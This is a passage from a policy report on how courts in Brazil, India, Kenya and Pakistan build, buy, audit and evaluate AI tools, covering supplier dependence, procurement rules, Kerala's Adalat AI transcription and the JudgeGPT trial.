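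However, a court that builds its own tools may be paying for work that another court has already done. In Brazil, 69 of the 157 projects summarise documents. A CNJ programme called Conecta is meant to help courts share what they build, but it had included only two of the projects in its national portfolio. Courts had neither submitted nor planned to submit 74 of them. Small teams are also slow to update tools, and a model that a court can afford to train will be much weaker than the best commercial ones.

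Downloading an existing model is a middle course between building one and using a developer's online service. Ten of the 51 Brazilian courts used Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and three used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A court that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep its files in-house, fine-tune the model on local legal language, and keep the same version for as long as it likes. The model is still foreign-made, but its developer cannot withdraw the court's copy. A court loses these advantages if it uses the same model through the developer's online service, and the CNJ's figures do not show how the courts accessed the models.

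Downloading a model makes most sense for confidential files, for languages that need fine-tuning and for simple tasks in very large numbers. If the STJ's 30 million documents averaged 3,000 word fragments each, they would total 90 billion fragments. At one dollar per million fragments, a rented model would cost about 90,000 dollars to process them once, and the court would pay again each time it changed the question. On the court's own machines, a second pass would mostly cost electricity and staff time. For a few hundred difficult documents a month, renting a stronger model is usually better. A small court may not have enough work to justify a server, so a national body could run one for all courts. Shared computing was among the main requests that Brazil's courts made to the CNJ.

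### India's budget and a Brazilian price

India has allotted 7,210 crore rupees to Phase III of eCourts, which began in 2023. According to the Ministry of Law and Justice, 53.57 crore of this, or about 0.74%, is for future technologies. The share for AI is smaller still, because that amount also covers blockchain. Training in information technology, including AI, receives 208.52 crore, nearly four times the amount for future technologies.

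The low percentage understates India's support for AI in courts, because Phase III also pays for scanning paper records and for cloud infrastructure, and AI tools need both. But the AI allocation is small, roughly 6 million dollars (at about 90 rupees to the dollar) for a country with some 20,000 judges.

Brazil's highest military court, the Superior Tribunal Militar, agreed to pay 708,000 reais for 24 months of a drafting tool called Minuta IA (*Contrato nº 52/2025*, 2025). The supplier, jAI, had quoted 5,000 reais a month for infrastructure and 2,400 reais per user for the whole period. At those rates, infrastructure would cost 120,000 reais and the remaining 588,000 would cover 245 users. Including infrastructure, each user would cost about 2,890 reais, or 525 dollars at 5.5 reais to the dollar. At that price, India's entire fund for future technologies would pay for about 11,000 users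 for two years, enough for roughly half the country's judges and none of their staff.

The comparison is rough, since a large buyer would negotiate a discount and India's fund covers development as well as use. Building can be cheaper per user if many courts share one tool. Minuta IA runs on Claude, Gemini and GPT models, so the Military Court bought an interface and a method built on foreign models similar to the one MARIA uses.

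A lack of money alone is unlikely to explain the wait for SUPACE's processors. A server with eight high-end AI processors costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so the Indian fund could pay for several. Getting the servers through public procurement, housing them and finding staff to run them may well be harder than paying for them.

### How in-house tools fail

Courts seldom publicly cancel the tools they build. More often the tools stagnate, which is harder to see. Brazil's 2025 count included only one discontinued project. It had passed its trial, and Rio de Janeiro's state court merged its function into another tool, ASSIS.

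A pilot can continue indefinitely if nobody has decided what result would end it. The Indian ministry's answers to parliament describe SUPACE and the filing-defect tool without giving an accuracy target or a date for a decision. Caution is reasonable for SUPACE because a misleading summary could influence a judge. Caution is a weaker reason to keep the filing-defect tool in a pilot, since a clerk can overrule a false alarm and the lawyer can correct a real defect. The registry could compare the defects the tool flags with those its clerks find, publish the result, and then extend the tool or drop it.

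Courts often have not measured their tools' accuracy, or have not published it. Of the 157 Brazilian projects, 13 had public performance reports, 53 had internal reports and 70 had none. The Supreme Federal Court's IT department tracks MARIA's response times, generation errors and text quality, but has no measure of whether a headnote is legally adequate. It learns of legal faults when staff report them, so it can miss any that reviewers overlook. Bhaskar and colleagues give no error rate for the Indian Supreme Court tools they describe.

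Losing the founding team can leave a court with software that nobody fully understands. In 33 of the 157 Brazilian projects, few or none of the current members had taken part from the start. Most teams reported little turnover, but most projects were new, so people had had little time to leave. Those who left most often did so because they transferred internally or passed the entrance exam for another public job. Courts can reduce this risk by documenting how a tool works, but 31 projects had no formal documentation and only seven had a test plan.

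## Buying from outside suppliers

Even courts that build their own AI tools usually rent the underlying model, so nearly every court or ministry that uses AI is a company's customer. How much this matters depends on how the AI is supplied.

Under a cloud contract, the court sends its text to the supplier's computers and pays by volume or by the month. It gets strong models without buying hardware, but the supplier sets the price at each renewal and decides when to retire models, often with only a few months' notice. A court that has refined its instructions for one version then has to test them again on the next one.

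When a court licenses an AI product, the vendor may be a different company from the one that supplies the model. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab's *AI for Justice* (2026), a study of India's courts for the United Nations Development Programme, uses the term "AI wrapper" for software that passes users' requests to an underlying model. Minuta IA, the drafting tool at Brazil's Superior Tribunal Militar, is software of this kind. The court has fixed the tool's price for 24 months, but a change in the price or terms of the underlying models could affect the court when it renews.

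A court pays nothing for a donated tool while the donor keeps funding it. But the court then has no payment to withhold if a fault goes unrepaired, and it may not know what each party agreed to. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab found that individual champions drive much of the AI adoption in India's courts, so a judge's transfer or retirement can disrupt it.

A judge who buys an individual subscription accepts standard terms that the court did not negotiate. Since the court has no contract with the company, it has no claim to the records if the judge leaves or the company closes the account. Consumer plans also often let the company train its models on conversations unless the user switches this off. In Brazil, Article 19 of the CNJ's Resolution 615 lets judges buy a subscription for their work only if their court offers no AI tool tailored to the judiciary. They must first take training, and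 with narrow exceptions they may not use the subscription on sealed files.

A foreign supplier also answers to its home government. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. Sanctions can cut off access altogether. In July 2025 the United States Treasury sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court. The sanctions generally barred American companies from dealing with him until the Treasury lifted them that December. They applied to him personally and not to the court, but an American company would have had to withdraw services such as a subscription in his own name.

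### São Paulo's contract with Microsoft

São Paulo's state court, the largest in Brazil, tried to have Microsoft build a new platform with AI functions for its electronic cases. In February 2019 it signed a five-year contract worth 1.32 billion reais, then about 350 million dollars, for a platform hosted in Microsoft's cloud. The court held no tender and relied on a law that lets public bodies commission innovative technology directly.

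A CNJ councillor suspended the contract within days. The CNJ already had a national case system, PJe, and limited courts' ability to develop alternatives. The councillor also worried about a foreign company holding the judicial records of Brazil's busiest court. The project never went ahead, and the court stayed with the system it already rented from Softplan, a Brazilian company. In 2025 it began moving to eproc, which federal courts in southern Brazil had developed.

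The CNJ had good reason to treat this purchase differently from an ordinary AI tool. If Google withdrew Gemini, staff at the Supreme Federal Court could write headnotes themselves, as they did before MARIA, but when a case platform stops, lawyers cannot file and judges cannot read the files. Blocking Microsoft still left the court dependent on another private supplier for years, and without the savings it expected from the new platform.

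### What the contracts have to contain

The CNJ put its objections into general rules in 2025. Article 20 of Resolution 615 governs the purchase of language models, and Article 16 §3 covers any company that provides storage, processing or AI services to the courts. The equivalent in India is Regulation 46 of the Supreme Court's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026*. They were still a draft in late November 2026, according to Jagran, a Hindi newspaper. The Kenyan Judiciary's draft policy covers outside tools in Chapter 5, lists the checks on suppliers in an appendix, and includes a part on procurement in its impact assessment form.

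| Duty | India (draft) | Brazil (in force) | Kenya (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Written approval from the Apex Body or the AI committee responsible | Court rates the risk itself; the national committee can change the rating | AI Governance Committee approves every system |
| Audit | Court's AI Secretariat may inspect the system and its data | Supplier may have to accept outside audits or send reports | Full audit access and independent audits |
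| Hosting | Court premises or "sovereign cloud" for sensitive data | Isolation and encryption, with no rule on location | Storage in Kenya "where appropriate" |
| Training on court data | Only with an AI committee's written approval | Only for authorised purposes; sealed data only after anonymisation | Form checks for a ban on secondary use |
| Ownership | Court owns tools made with its data, or gets a permanent free licence | No equivalent in Articles 16 and 20 | No equivalent in Chapter 5 or its appendix |
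| Breach | Termination, liability and indemnity | Termination and penalties for defying Brazilian law or rulings | Clauses on accountability and service levels |
| Leaving | Courts need a fall-back plan, but Regulation 46 has no exit clause | General aim of avoiding a single provider | Form includes an exit and transition plan |

India's draft has the longest list of duties, and some probably reach further than its drafters intended. It defines "court data" as any data that a court generates or possesses, which on a literal reading includes published judgments. When someone develops a tool using court data, the responsible authority must ensure that the court owns the tool or has a permanent, royalty-free licence to it. Most large models were almost certainly trained on published Indian judgments, so a court could in theory demand a free licence to those models. No large provider would agree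 to this. The clause makes more sense for a tool that a supplier trains on case files the court provides.

The hosting clause is too vague because the draft does not define "sovereign cloud". A cautious court might take the term to mean a government data centre, while a supplier might offer an American company's data centre in Mumbai, which would still be subject to the CLOUD Act. The clause applies to any system that handles "sensitive judicial data", which includes the identity of any party, witness or lawyer and so covers almost every case file.

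Kenya's draft policy prohibits more than its judiciary seems to want. It bars everyone from using external AI tools to process confidential case information, and its ban on third-party tools expressly covers witness statements. It defines third-party tools as those developed and operated by outside vendors and accessed through external platforms, software or the cloud. That includes a transcription service on a supplier's servers. Yet Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that Adalat AI, an Indian maker of court transcription software, had launched a pilot in Kenya. The draft also contains detailed procurement rules for vendors, which would have little purpose if vendors could never handle case files. The final policy should say whether an approved supplier under contract is exempt.

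Kenya's supplier checks also work against its principle of preferring locally developed or locally validated tools. The appendix favours systems certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) point out in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that this standard certifies an organisation's procedures and documents, not the behaviour of its systems, and that the certifying bodies and certified organisations are almost all in richer countries. A Nairobi start-up with a good Swahili model might therefore score worse than a multinational that has never tested its product on Kenyan speech.

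Brazil's most distinctive clause, Article 16 §3, requires suppliers to comply with Brazilian judicial decisions, including rulings unrelated to the contract, and requires courts to watch for violations and report them. The CNJ probably had in mind events like the Supreme Federal Court's 2024 decision to block the social network X, which lasted more than a month, after X defied the court's orders. The clause gives courts a sanction against a company that ignores a judgment, but a court that cannot work without the supplier will hesitate to use it.

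### What a small buyer can obtain

A large model provider readily agrees to terms it already offers every business customer. These usually include a promise not to train on the customer's data, encryption, recognised security certificates, a data-processing agreement and customer ownership of the output. Many providers also offer to keep prompts only briefly or not at all, sometimes on request. A court in Nairobi can therefore meet most of Brazil's Article 20 by choosing the business version of a product and reading its terms. Whether the data stay in the country depends mainly on whether the provider already has a data centre there, since it is unlikely to build one for a single court.

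The same court is very unlikely to get the right to inspect the model itself. Providers treat the architecture and training data of their best models as trade secrets and normally offer auditors' reports instead of access. They also seldom let customers run these models on their own machines, promise to keep one version for many years, or accept unlimited liability. India's draft requires "complete technical documentation" of a system's architecture and training data. A supplier whose product runs on a rented model could not fulfil this clause, because the model's developer would not have given it the information.

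Indemnity, a supplier's promise to cover the court's losses, may also fail to protect the court. A small local supplier may accept the clause because it needs the contract, but may not have the money to pay if a leak of witness statements leads to lawsuits. A large provider has the money but will usually cap its liability. India's draft requires a check of each supplier's financial standing, which helps only if the court turns away suppliers that fail it.

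Brazil's resolution has more realistic rules for inspecting systems. Under Article 1, a court can audit a system by monitoring how it uses data and what it produces, without unrestricted access to the source code. India's draft instead allows exceptions. Under Regulation 56, a chief justice may relax almost any provision for a particular system, with written reasons, as long as the general principles still hold. This could let a court use a helpful tool despite a requirement that no supplier can meet. But a supplier that knows about this power will ask for an exception, and each High Court would have to handle that request alone.

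Courts can negotiate better terms by buying together. A national body that negotiates for thousands of judges can offer a supplier more business than one court can, and it needs only one team of lawyers to read the terms. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab suggest standard contract clauses so that each Indian court does not have to write its own. A court can also choose an open-weight model and invite several companies to host it. The court would still depend on its host, but it could move to another one and keep the same model.

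### Adalat AI in Kerala

Since 1 November 2025, courts across Kerala have had to record witness depositions with Adalat AI, speech-to-text software from a single outside supplier. Before this, the presiding judge wrote the testimony down or dictated it to a typist, according to Bar and Bench's *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool*. The High Court made the tool compulsory after a pilot in a few trial courts.

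The supplier, also called Adalat AI, is a Bangalore-based nonprofit founded by Utkarsh Saxena, a lawyer, and Arghya Bhattacharya, an engineer. By autumn 2026 more than 6,000 courtrooms in 11 states were using its technology, according to the organisation's own figures in Bar and Bench's *Legal-tech nonprofit Adalat AI joins Y Combinator*. Bhattacharya told researchers at Stanford in October 2025 that the organisation fine-tunes its own models and runs them on servers in India because courts would not adopt the software otherwise (transcript in Stanford Law School's *Adalat AI*, 2025).

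Charities pay most of the cost. Stanford Social Innovation Review lists MIT Solve, Echoing Green and The/Nudge Institute among the main supporters and reports that Indian courts get the software free. It puts the running cost at 20 to 30 million rupees a year, or about 240,000 to 360,000 dollars. That estimate is probably out of date, because Bhattacharya described a team of about 30 people, and the higher figure would cover only 12,000 dollars per person, even with nothing spent on servers. Bhattacharya also said that one state had begun to fund the work, without naming it.

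India could afford to take over these payments. The eCourts allocation for future technologies would cover the higher estimate for almost 18 years, or for more than three years if the real cost were five times as high. The obstacle was the lack of a budget line. Bhattacharya said courts had no precedent for paying for such technology.

If Adalat AI shut down, the finished records would be safe. Once a deposition has been recorded and signed, staff upload it to the district courts' own case system, where the parties and lawyers can read it, according to International Business Times India's *Kerala HC goes digital, AI set to transform court processes*. Recording new hearings would be harder. When Adalat AI is unavailable, judges may use only platforms that the High Court's IT directorate has vetted, according to Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm*. A court without a vetted alternative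 would have to return to handwriting and typists, which works only if it still employs enough typists. In Andhra Pradesh, a stenographer said the software had freed staff for other tasks and expected to be transferred to another department, according to ThePrint's *4000 Indian courts have done away with typing*.

The government's Digital Courts 2.1, the obvious replacement for Adalat AI, is designed to help judges dictate orders and judgments, according to *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). A judge dictating into a microphone is much easier to transcribe than a nervous witness speaking a local dialect. ThePrint reports that Adalat AI's early trials in Malayalam, Kerala's main language, produced transcripts full of errors, and that the tool was improved before its wider rollout. A new supplier would probably have to go through the same testing and improvement.

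The tool's encryption could make it harder to change suppliers. Bhattacharya says that each user's computer generates a key that only the user holds, and that even a thief who broke into the servers could not read the data. This protects well against leaks and against the supplier itself. But the tool also saves audio, which typists use to correct transcripts. If the encryption covers those recordings, and a judge retires or loses the key, the High Court may be unable to recover them for an appeal or move them to a new system. The court needs a safe way to recover keys, through a process it controls.

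The second question is who knows about the tool's faults. Judges report problems directly to Adalat AI's support team and send copies to the High Court's technology office, while an officer in each district reports monthly on the rollout. ThePrint describes WhatsApp groups in which judges post questions and the supplier's staff answer. This direct support is quick and probably explains much of the tool's popularity. Over time, though, the supplier learns which accents and terms cause problems, while the court will know only what the copied messages and monthly reports contain.

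Adalat AI's future is also undecided. Bhattacharya named three possible sources of income: sales to law firms and arbitration centres, government funding, and sales to wealthier countries. *Adalat AI*, a business-school case study (Doherty, Siegelman and Hattendorf, 2026), describes the founders weighing whether to stay a nonprofit, become a for-profit or hybrid company, or spin off commercial products. They planned to spend September to December 2026 in San Francisco with Y Combinator, an American programme for start-ups. None of this suggests that they intend to abandon the courts, and more income would make the service more secure. But Kerala's judges have to use the product whatever the founders decide, so the High Court should have a written commitment on price, notice and continuity.

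### Services now, and the end of the subsidy

The case for free or subsidised AI is strongest where the alternative is very bad. A judge in Patna told ThePrint that he had no stenographer and wrote out testimony by hand, sometimes so illegibly that a colleague later called him several times a day to ask what it meant. With Adalat AI, he said, he could dispose of eight cases a day instead of four. This is one judge's estimate, but refusing the tool until the state had a budget for it would have left him writing testimony by hand.

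Adalat AI's founders say they work as a charity because courts had no money for such tools, so someone had to show that the tools worked before a government would pay. One state's decision to start paying is some evidence for this strategy. Bhattacharya's model is Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, and UPI, its payment network, which he says outsiders built before the government took them over. Aadhaar is an imperfect precedent, because a government authority ran it from the beginning and the state never had to negotiate a takeover.

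The partnership that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, and the Gates Foundation announced in May 2026 raises the same questions on a far larger scale. Its 200 million dollars would run Adalat AI for more than 500 years at the higher cost estimate. Both partners' stated missions would justify such spending. Anthropic aims to help the world pass safely through the transition to transformative AI, and the foundation aims to give every person the chance of a healthy and productive life. Supporters can fairly argue that a clinic or school that gets a strong model now gains years of use, and that poor countries would otherwise get these models last.

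Critics worry that recipients of subsidized products will become dependent on the supplier. Staff learn one company's product, engineers write software around it, and records accumulate in its format. When the subsidy ends, the recipient has to pay the full price or rebuild, and the supplier knows what rebuilding would cost. A free product can also drive out local companies that might have offered an alternative. All of this can happen even if the supplier doesn't plan it.

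How serious the objection is depends largely on the form of the subsidy. A ministry can choose its own model if it receives unrestricted cash, but not if it receives credit for one company's models. A published end date and an agreed price afterwards let a finance ministry plan, and a grant can also cover a trial with a second provider.

Funders could also insist on proof that a tool works. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that no major funder of important AI systems in the Global South requires independent evaluation as a condition of funding, and that funders are better placed than anyone else to require it. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such evaluations and would gain from the requirement. Their argument is still good, because a recipient that gets a tool free has little reason to commission a study that might make it lose the tool.

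### What technological sovereignty can mean

Many of these rules reflect a wish for technological sovereignty, a state's control over the technology its institutions need. The preamble to Brazil's Resolution 615 lists threats to sovereignty among the risks of generative AI, and Article 38 is meant to avoid dependence on any single provider. Kenya's draft links data sovereignty to judicial independence.

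Courts have a better claim than most public bodies to control over the software they buy, because they hear cases against technology companies, and sometimes against the interests of those companies' home governments. A litigant who sues Google would reasonably want assurance that Google cannot read the judge's draft or switch off the judge's software. Confidentiality terms address the first concern, but a court can guard against the second only if it can change supplier.

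The usual objection to insisting on domestic models is that they will be weaker, which harms litigants whose cases take longer or whose testimony the software mishears. A domestic supplier can also fail, raise prices or neglect its product, and it has a commercial interest in calling its foreign competitors a threat to sovereignty.

The supplier most under national control is often the government, which is also the courts' most frequent litigant. India's National Informatics Centre, for example, belongs to the executive and builds tools for judges. India's draft defines a private entity as one that the government does not own, control or manage, so the contract duties in Regulation 46 would not apply to the centre, though the draft's other rules on audits and data would. If a court fears that a foreign company will read its files and wants written guarantees against this, it should want the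 same guarantees from its own government's programmers.

A court needs to know who can read its data, whose orders the supplier must obey, and who can switch off or repair the tool. These questions are more useful than asking about the supplier's nationality. An American model running on the court's own machines may do better on these points than a domestic product that relies on a rented model hosted abroad.

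### A test for dependence

A court can check how dependent it is on a supplier by asking whether it could move its data, replace the model and resume work within a set time. It should set that limit before signing the contract, based on how long a disruption it could tolerate. Thirty days might be reasonable for a tool that drafts headnotes, but a court can hardly function for a day without its case management system.

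The court should test whether it can manage without the supplier. It can export everything the supplier holds, including audio, logs and encryption keys, and open the files in other software. It can keep a few hundred examples that staff have already checked and run them through a second model. A few courtrooms can also work without the tool for a day. India's draft would require periodic tests of each court's fall-back plan, which would cover working without the tool but not the export or the second model.

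Brazil's Supreme Federal Court could probably manage without MARIA's current supplier, because it holds its own opinions and published headnotes, which it could use to test another model, and its staff can write headnotes by hand. São Paulo almost certainly could not have managed without Microsoft if it had bought the platform it wanted, because its files, software and daily work would all have been in the company's cloud. Kerala is in between. Its signed depositions are safe and its judges can still write by hand, but the state has yet to show that it can recover the audio or find a second system that understands Malayalam witnesses.

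The contract should then reflect the result. If a court needs six months to leave a supplier that can end the service with 60 days' notice, it should negotiate a longer notice period or keep a second supplier ready.

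## Testing whether a tool helps

A court may have full control of a tool and still lose time by using it. To find out whether it does, the court has to compare the time the tool saves with the time people spend checking its output and fixing its mistakes.

### A break-even calculation

The net time saved on a document equals the drafting time saved, minus the checking time, minus the probability of an error multiplied by the time needed to deal with it. In a hypothetical example, a tool saves a clerk 30 minutes on a draft order, and checking the draft takes 12 minutes. After checking, 5% of drafts contain a serious error, and each error leads to 120 minutes of corrections and extra hearings. The court saves 30 − 12 − (0.05 × 120) = 12 minutes per draft. At an error rate of 20%, dealing with errors takes an average of 24 minutes per draft, and the court loses 6 minutes. The court breaks even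 at an error rate of 15%.

Checking time and the error rate depend on each other. A clerk who checks for 4 minutes instead of 12 seems to save 8 minutes, but the saving disappears if the error rate rises by about seven percentage points.

The court time needed to correct an error is the hardest number to estimate. An average of about two hours could come from 99 errors that take an hour each and one that takes 100 hours, such as a wrongful eviction that an appeal court has to undo. A short trial of the tool would probably miss the 100-hour error. Counting only court time also leaves out what the evicted tenant loses.

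Small tests also give only a rough estimate of the error rate. Of the 17 headnotes that Burgos had MARIA draft, one (about 6%) contained an invented fact before anyone checked them. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 29% (the 95% confidence interval), so it could be above or below 15%. Five errors in 100 drafts would narrow the range to roughly 2% to 11%.

### From impact assessment to pilot

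The draft policy of the Judiciary of Kenya requires an impact assessment before the judiciary approves or buys a system. The form has 13 parts, which cover:

- the project, the system's design, its legal basis and its data
- risks, mitigation, human oversight and transparency
- procurement, testing and public consultation
- monitoring and final approval

The testing part of the form has fields for accuracy, bias and user feedback, which project teams cannot fill in until the tool has run, so they will have to return to the form after each stage. The form also has a field for the problem the tool should solve, but none for how long the task takes today. Without that figure, nobody can calculate the time saved.

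Regulation 35 of India's draft, attached to the Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026), would also require an assessment before approval. The assessment would have to cover training data, security, and the risks of bias, error and misuse, but not whether the tool helps. Regulation 16 would create a presumption in favour of responsible adoption and require written reasons for refusing a tool. A committee with no measurements of a tool's benefit would therefore find it easier to approve a useless tool than to reject it.

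In Brazil, Article 13 of the CNJ's Resolution 615 requires, among other things, that a high-risk tool have plain-language documentation and automatic logs that the court can use to evaluate accuracy before the tool goes into production. Article 14 adds a continuous impact assessment, in which the bar, prosecutors and public defenders should take part where possible. Both articles apply only to high-risk tools, and courts rated only six of the 157 projects in the CNJ's 2025 count as high-risk.

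The next step is an isolated test. Under Regulation 36, Indian authorities could order one for a limited time, using documented measures such as accuracy, reliability and fairness, and courts could not use the output in real cases. A court could run the tool on closed files and compare the results with what its staff wrote at the time. Unpublished files are best, because published judgments may be in the model's training data. This kind of test is useful for counting errors, but it is a poor way to measure how long the work takes, because clerks know they are being watched and do not have the time pressure of a real hearing.

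Accuracy scores can mislead when a tool looks for something rare. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe a Latin American model that predicted which children the authorities would separate from their families. It scored 0.94, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen separated child a higher risk than a randomly chosen other child 94% of the time. But the authorities separated only about three children in 1,000. The model issued alerts for the top 5% of scores, which included 73% of the separated children, so it would flag about 50 children in every 1,000 to find about two of the three. A court testing software that detects forged documents, for example, should ask what share of forgeries it finds and what share of its alerts are correct.

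A pilot tests how a tool performs in real work. Kenya's draft requires one in designated courts before full use, and the first pilots would focus on areas with large backlogs or many documents. These courts need help most, but their results are harder to interpret because a court that has had an unusually bad year tends to improve the next year even without a new tool. The judiciary could list 20 suitable courts, choose ten at random to receive the tool, and compare the two groups before extending it to the rest.

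### Who audits, and who sees the result

India's Regulation 38 would require technical, legal and ethical audits at least once a year, conducted "in-house". It would bar courts from sharing source code, algorithms or datasets with a third party for an audit outside court premises.

This caution is reasonable because case files identify witnesses, and any copy that leaves the building could leak. An outside auditor may also work for companies or government departments with cases before the court.

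The court's AI Secretariat would be checking its own work. It would supervise isolated tests, audit suppliers' systems and certify administrative tools as reliable. Under Regulation 8, staff would no longer have to verify a certified tool's output. If the Secretariat certified an unreliable tool, it would therefore remove the human check and also be responsible for finding the resulting errors. India could reduce this risk by letting outside experts work on court premises, using the court's own machines, without taking copies away.

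Kenya's draft requires suppliers to submit to independent audits and to give the judiciary full audit access. This makes it harder to overlook the faults of a favoured tool, but Kenya may struggle to find auditors. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of AI systems in use across the Global South over ten years, and no full audit in Sub-Saharan Africa. Lighter reviews are feasible. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation worked with the German development agency GIZ to assess 13 systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, including a Kenyan chatbot for finding government services, and identified practical improvements to each.

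Even an independent audit can go unpublished. The audit of the child-separation model was finished in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Six years later, the auditors could not say whether anyone had acted on their recommendations. Kenya's draft does not clearly require anyone to publish audit results.

Brazil relies more on publication. Courts write their own impact assessments, but Article 14 requires them to publish the findings. Under Article 5, the bar and the public prosecutor's office can see the assessments when there are signs that a tool violates rights, and can petition the national AI committee for an audit. This makes it more likely that someone sceptical will read a flattering assessment. Full publication can help people evade a tool, for instance by revealing what makes a lawsuit look abusive, but courts can publish error rates without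 revealing those details. Combining Kenya's outside auditors with Brazil's publication rule would be better than any of the three systems alone.

### Deciding when to stop

All three sets of rules provide for stopping a harmful tool. Brazil's resolution requires courts to discontinue tools that have bias the court cannot remove, fall under its prohibitions, or remain too opaque after attempts to correct them. India's draft would make continued use depend on audit findings and let a committee suspend a system after a prohibited use. In Kenya, each project team must fill in a line for "decommissioning conditions" on a form.

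None of them expressly requires a court to drop a tool that does no harm but saves no time. Such a tool still costs money and takes up attention, and by the end of a pilot its sponsors have a reason to ask for another six months. Courts should therefore write down the stopping rule before the pilot begins. In the illustrative case, the court could end the pilot if more than 15% of checked drafts contained a serious error, or if staff were saving no time after six months.

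### The trial in Pakistan

The largest test of judges using generative AI took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) studied JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built with the country's Federal Judicial Academy. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes before it answers.

The trial enrolled 1,559 volunteers, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group of 1,197 received the tool and six evening classes on how to use it. Another 180 received the tool and a general course on technology and law, and 182 received only the general course.

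The classes greatly increased use. Judges who took them logged in about 56 times and sent 212 prompts on average, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts among judges who had the tool but only the general course. The classes also shifted use towards summarising and improving text, and away from open legal questions, where invented answers are more likely. But in about a fifth of all prompts, judges asked for more substantive help, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasoning with little input from them.

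In the median district, about 20% of judges took the classes in the first round, in March 2024. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that such a district resolved 1,848 more cases that year than it would have with no trained judges, a gain of 6.3%.

This estimate is weaker than the size of the trial suggests. The court records count cases by district, so the analysis compares districts where a large share of judges were trained with districts where a small share were. That share depends partly on how many judges volunteered, and keen judges may be more common in districts that were improving anyway. The comparison excludes the two groups without the special classes, because they took their course in 2025 and the records end in 2024. However, districts with high and low shares looked similar beforehand, and the result holds when the analysis leaves out any one region.

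The size of the effect is also hard to believe. It implies that training every judge in a district would raise output by about 32%. Participants decided 115 cases a month on average, so each trained judge would have to resolve about 440 more a year. Yet judges who took the classes sent JudgeGPT only a little over 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks, so each prompt would have had to produce about two additional resolved cases. The true gain is probably much smaller. The tool may still be worth having. Mehmood and colleagues estimate net savings of $38.50 for every dollar spent on it, so even a tenth of the estimated effect would cover its running costs.

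The trial found no sign that quality suffered. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, although reversals by higher courts will take years to appear. Another AI model, comparing opinions blind, rated judges' later opinions better than their earlier ones 59% of the time in the trained group and 42% in the control group. But this analysis covered opinions from only 259 judges, and the difference could be due to chance. Neither measure would reliably catch a rare, disastrous error.

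The trial did not time individual tasks, and trained judges did not report spending significantly less time on legal research. More than half of the control group said they used generative AI frequently, so the trial probably compares JudgeGPT partly with ordinary chatbots. The trial is therefore better evidence on whether a court should offer its own tool than on whether AI helps judges at all.

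### What other courts have measured

Randomised evidence from other courts is scarce. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes the first field trial of AI risk scores, which predict outcomes such as reoffending. The trial's results are of little use to courts in Brazil, which are barred from using such predictions to justify decisions, or in India, where the draft would ban risk scoring altogether. *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance* (2026) describes a model that ranks prosecutors' case files in Mexico. Researchers have tested it on past data and plan a randomised trial to see whether it helps staff get through more cases.

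Brazil's courts have more data on how much their AI tools are used than on how much they help. Ferrari reports that ChatJT, the labour courts' chatbot, had over 26,000 users and more than a million conversations by November 2025. That is about 38 conversations per user in eight months, which suggests people find it useful but does not show how much time it saves.

National totals are also weak evidence that a tool helps. *Judiciário brasileiro alcança recorde de produtividade em 2025* (Nogueira, 2026) reports that Brazil's courts decided more cases in 2025 than they received. But the backlog was already falling in 2024, when many of today's tools were new or did not yet exist.

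Better studies need not be expensive. Ferrari notes that the automatic log required by Resolution 615 lets researchers study how AI affects judicial work. Comparing logged and unlogged cases would mislead if judges used AI mainly for easy ones. Courts seldom have enough trainers to introduce a new tool everywhere at once, so they could avoid this problem by drawing lots to decide which offices receive it first. Mehmood and colleagues cite a nationwide randomised experiment on the use of data in which Kenya's courts have already taken part.

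Transcription should be easier to test, because a court can compare the output with the recording. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. It counts a missing "um" the same as a missing "not", although leaving out "not" reverses what a witness said. A court should therefore also count the errors that change the meaning.

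The human transcript used to score speech recognition software can contain errors. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a 2021 audit of commercial speech recognition for Indian users, which found that poor human labelling can distort the results. If a typist has tidied up a witness's dialect, software that records the actual words will look inaccurate. Related audits of commercial services found that performance fell sharply on Indian faces and voices, so a supplier's score on American or British speech is little evidence of how well its software will work in a courtroom in Kerala.

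Translations are harder to score because a text has no single correct translation. Bilingual lawyers who don't know whether a person or a machine produced the text can mark errors that change its legal meaning. India's SUVAS translations would be a good place to start, since people already review them and the courts could record the corrections.

### When lawyers use AI too

A tool that works well in one courtroom may not shorten the queue of cases if AI also makes it cheaper to sue. Rest of World, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that Brazil received 39 million new lawsuits in a year, up 46% since 2020, as lawyers also adopted AI.

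AI probably explains only a small part of that rise. The increase implies about 26.7 million new cases in 2020, when the pandemic depressed filings. The CNJ had counted about 30 million in 2019, so part of the growth is a recovery. New cases reached 35.3 million in 2023, according to the CNJ's *The Justice 4.0 Program* (2025), so about 70% of the reported rise had happened by the end of the first full year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

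Growth in new cases did speed up afterwards, from about 4% a year between 2019 and 2023 to about 7% a year between 2023 and 2025. Courts received 40.7 million new cases in 2025, compared with about 38.2 million if growth had continued at the earlier rate. The difference of 2.5 million is a rough estimate of how many cases AI could have added, and it is less than a fifth of the increase since 2020.

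Even that difference may have other causes. *O crescimento de processos na Justiça Trabalhista* (Gullino, 2026) reports that new labour claims were still rising in 2026. A 2021 ruling by the Supreme Federal Court probably contributed to the rise, because it reduced the risk that workers with legal aid would have to pay the other side's fees if they lost.

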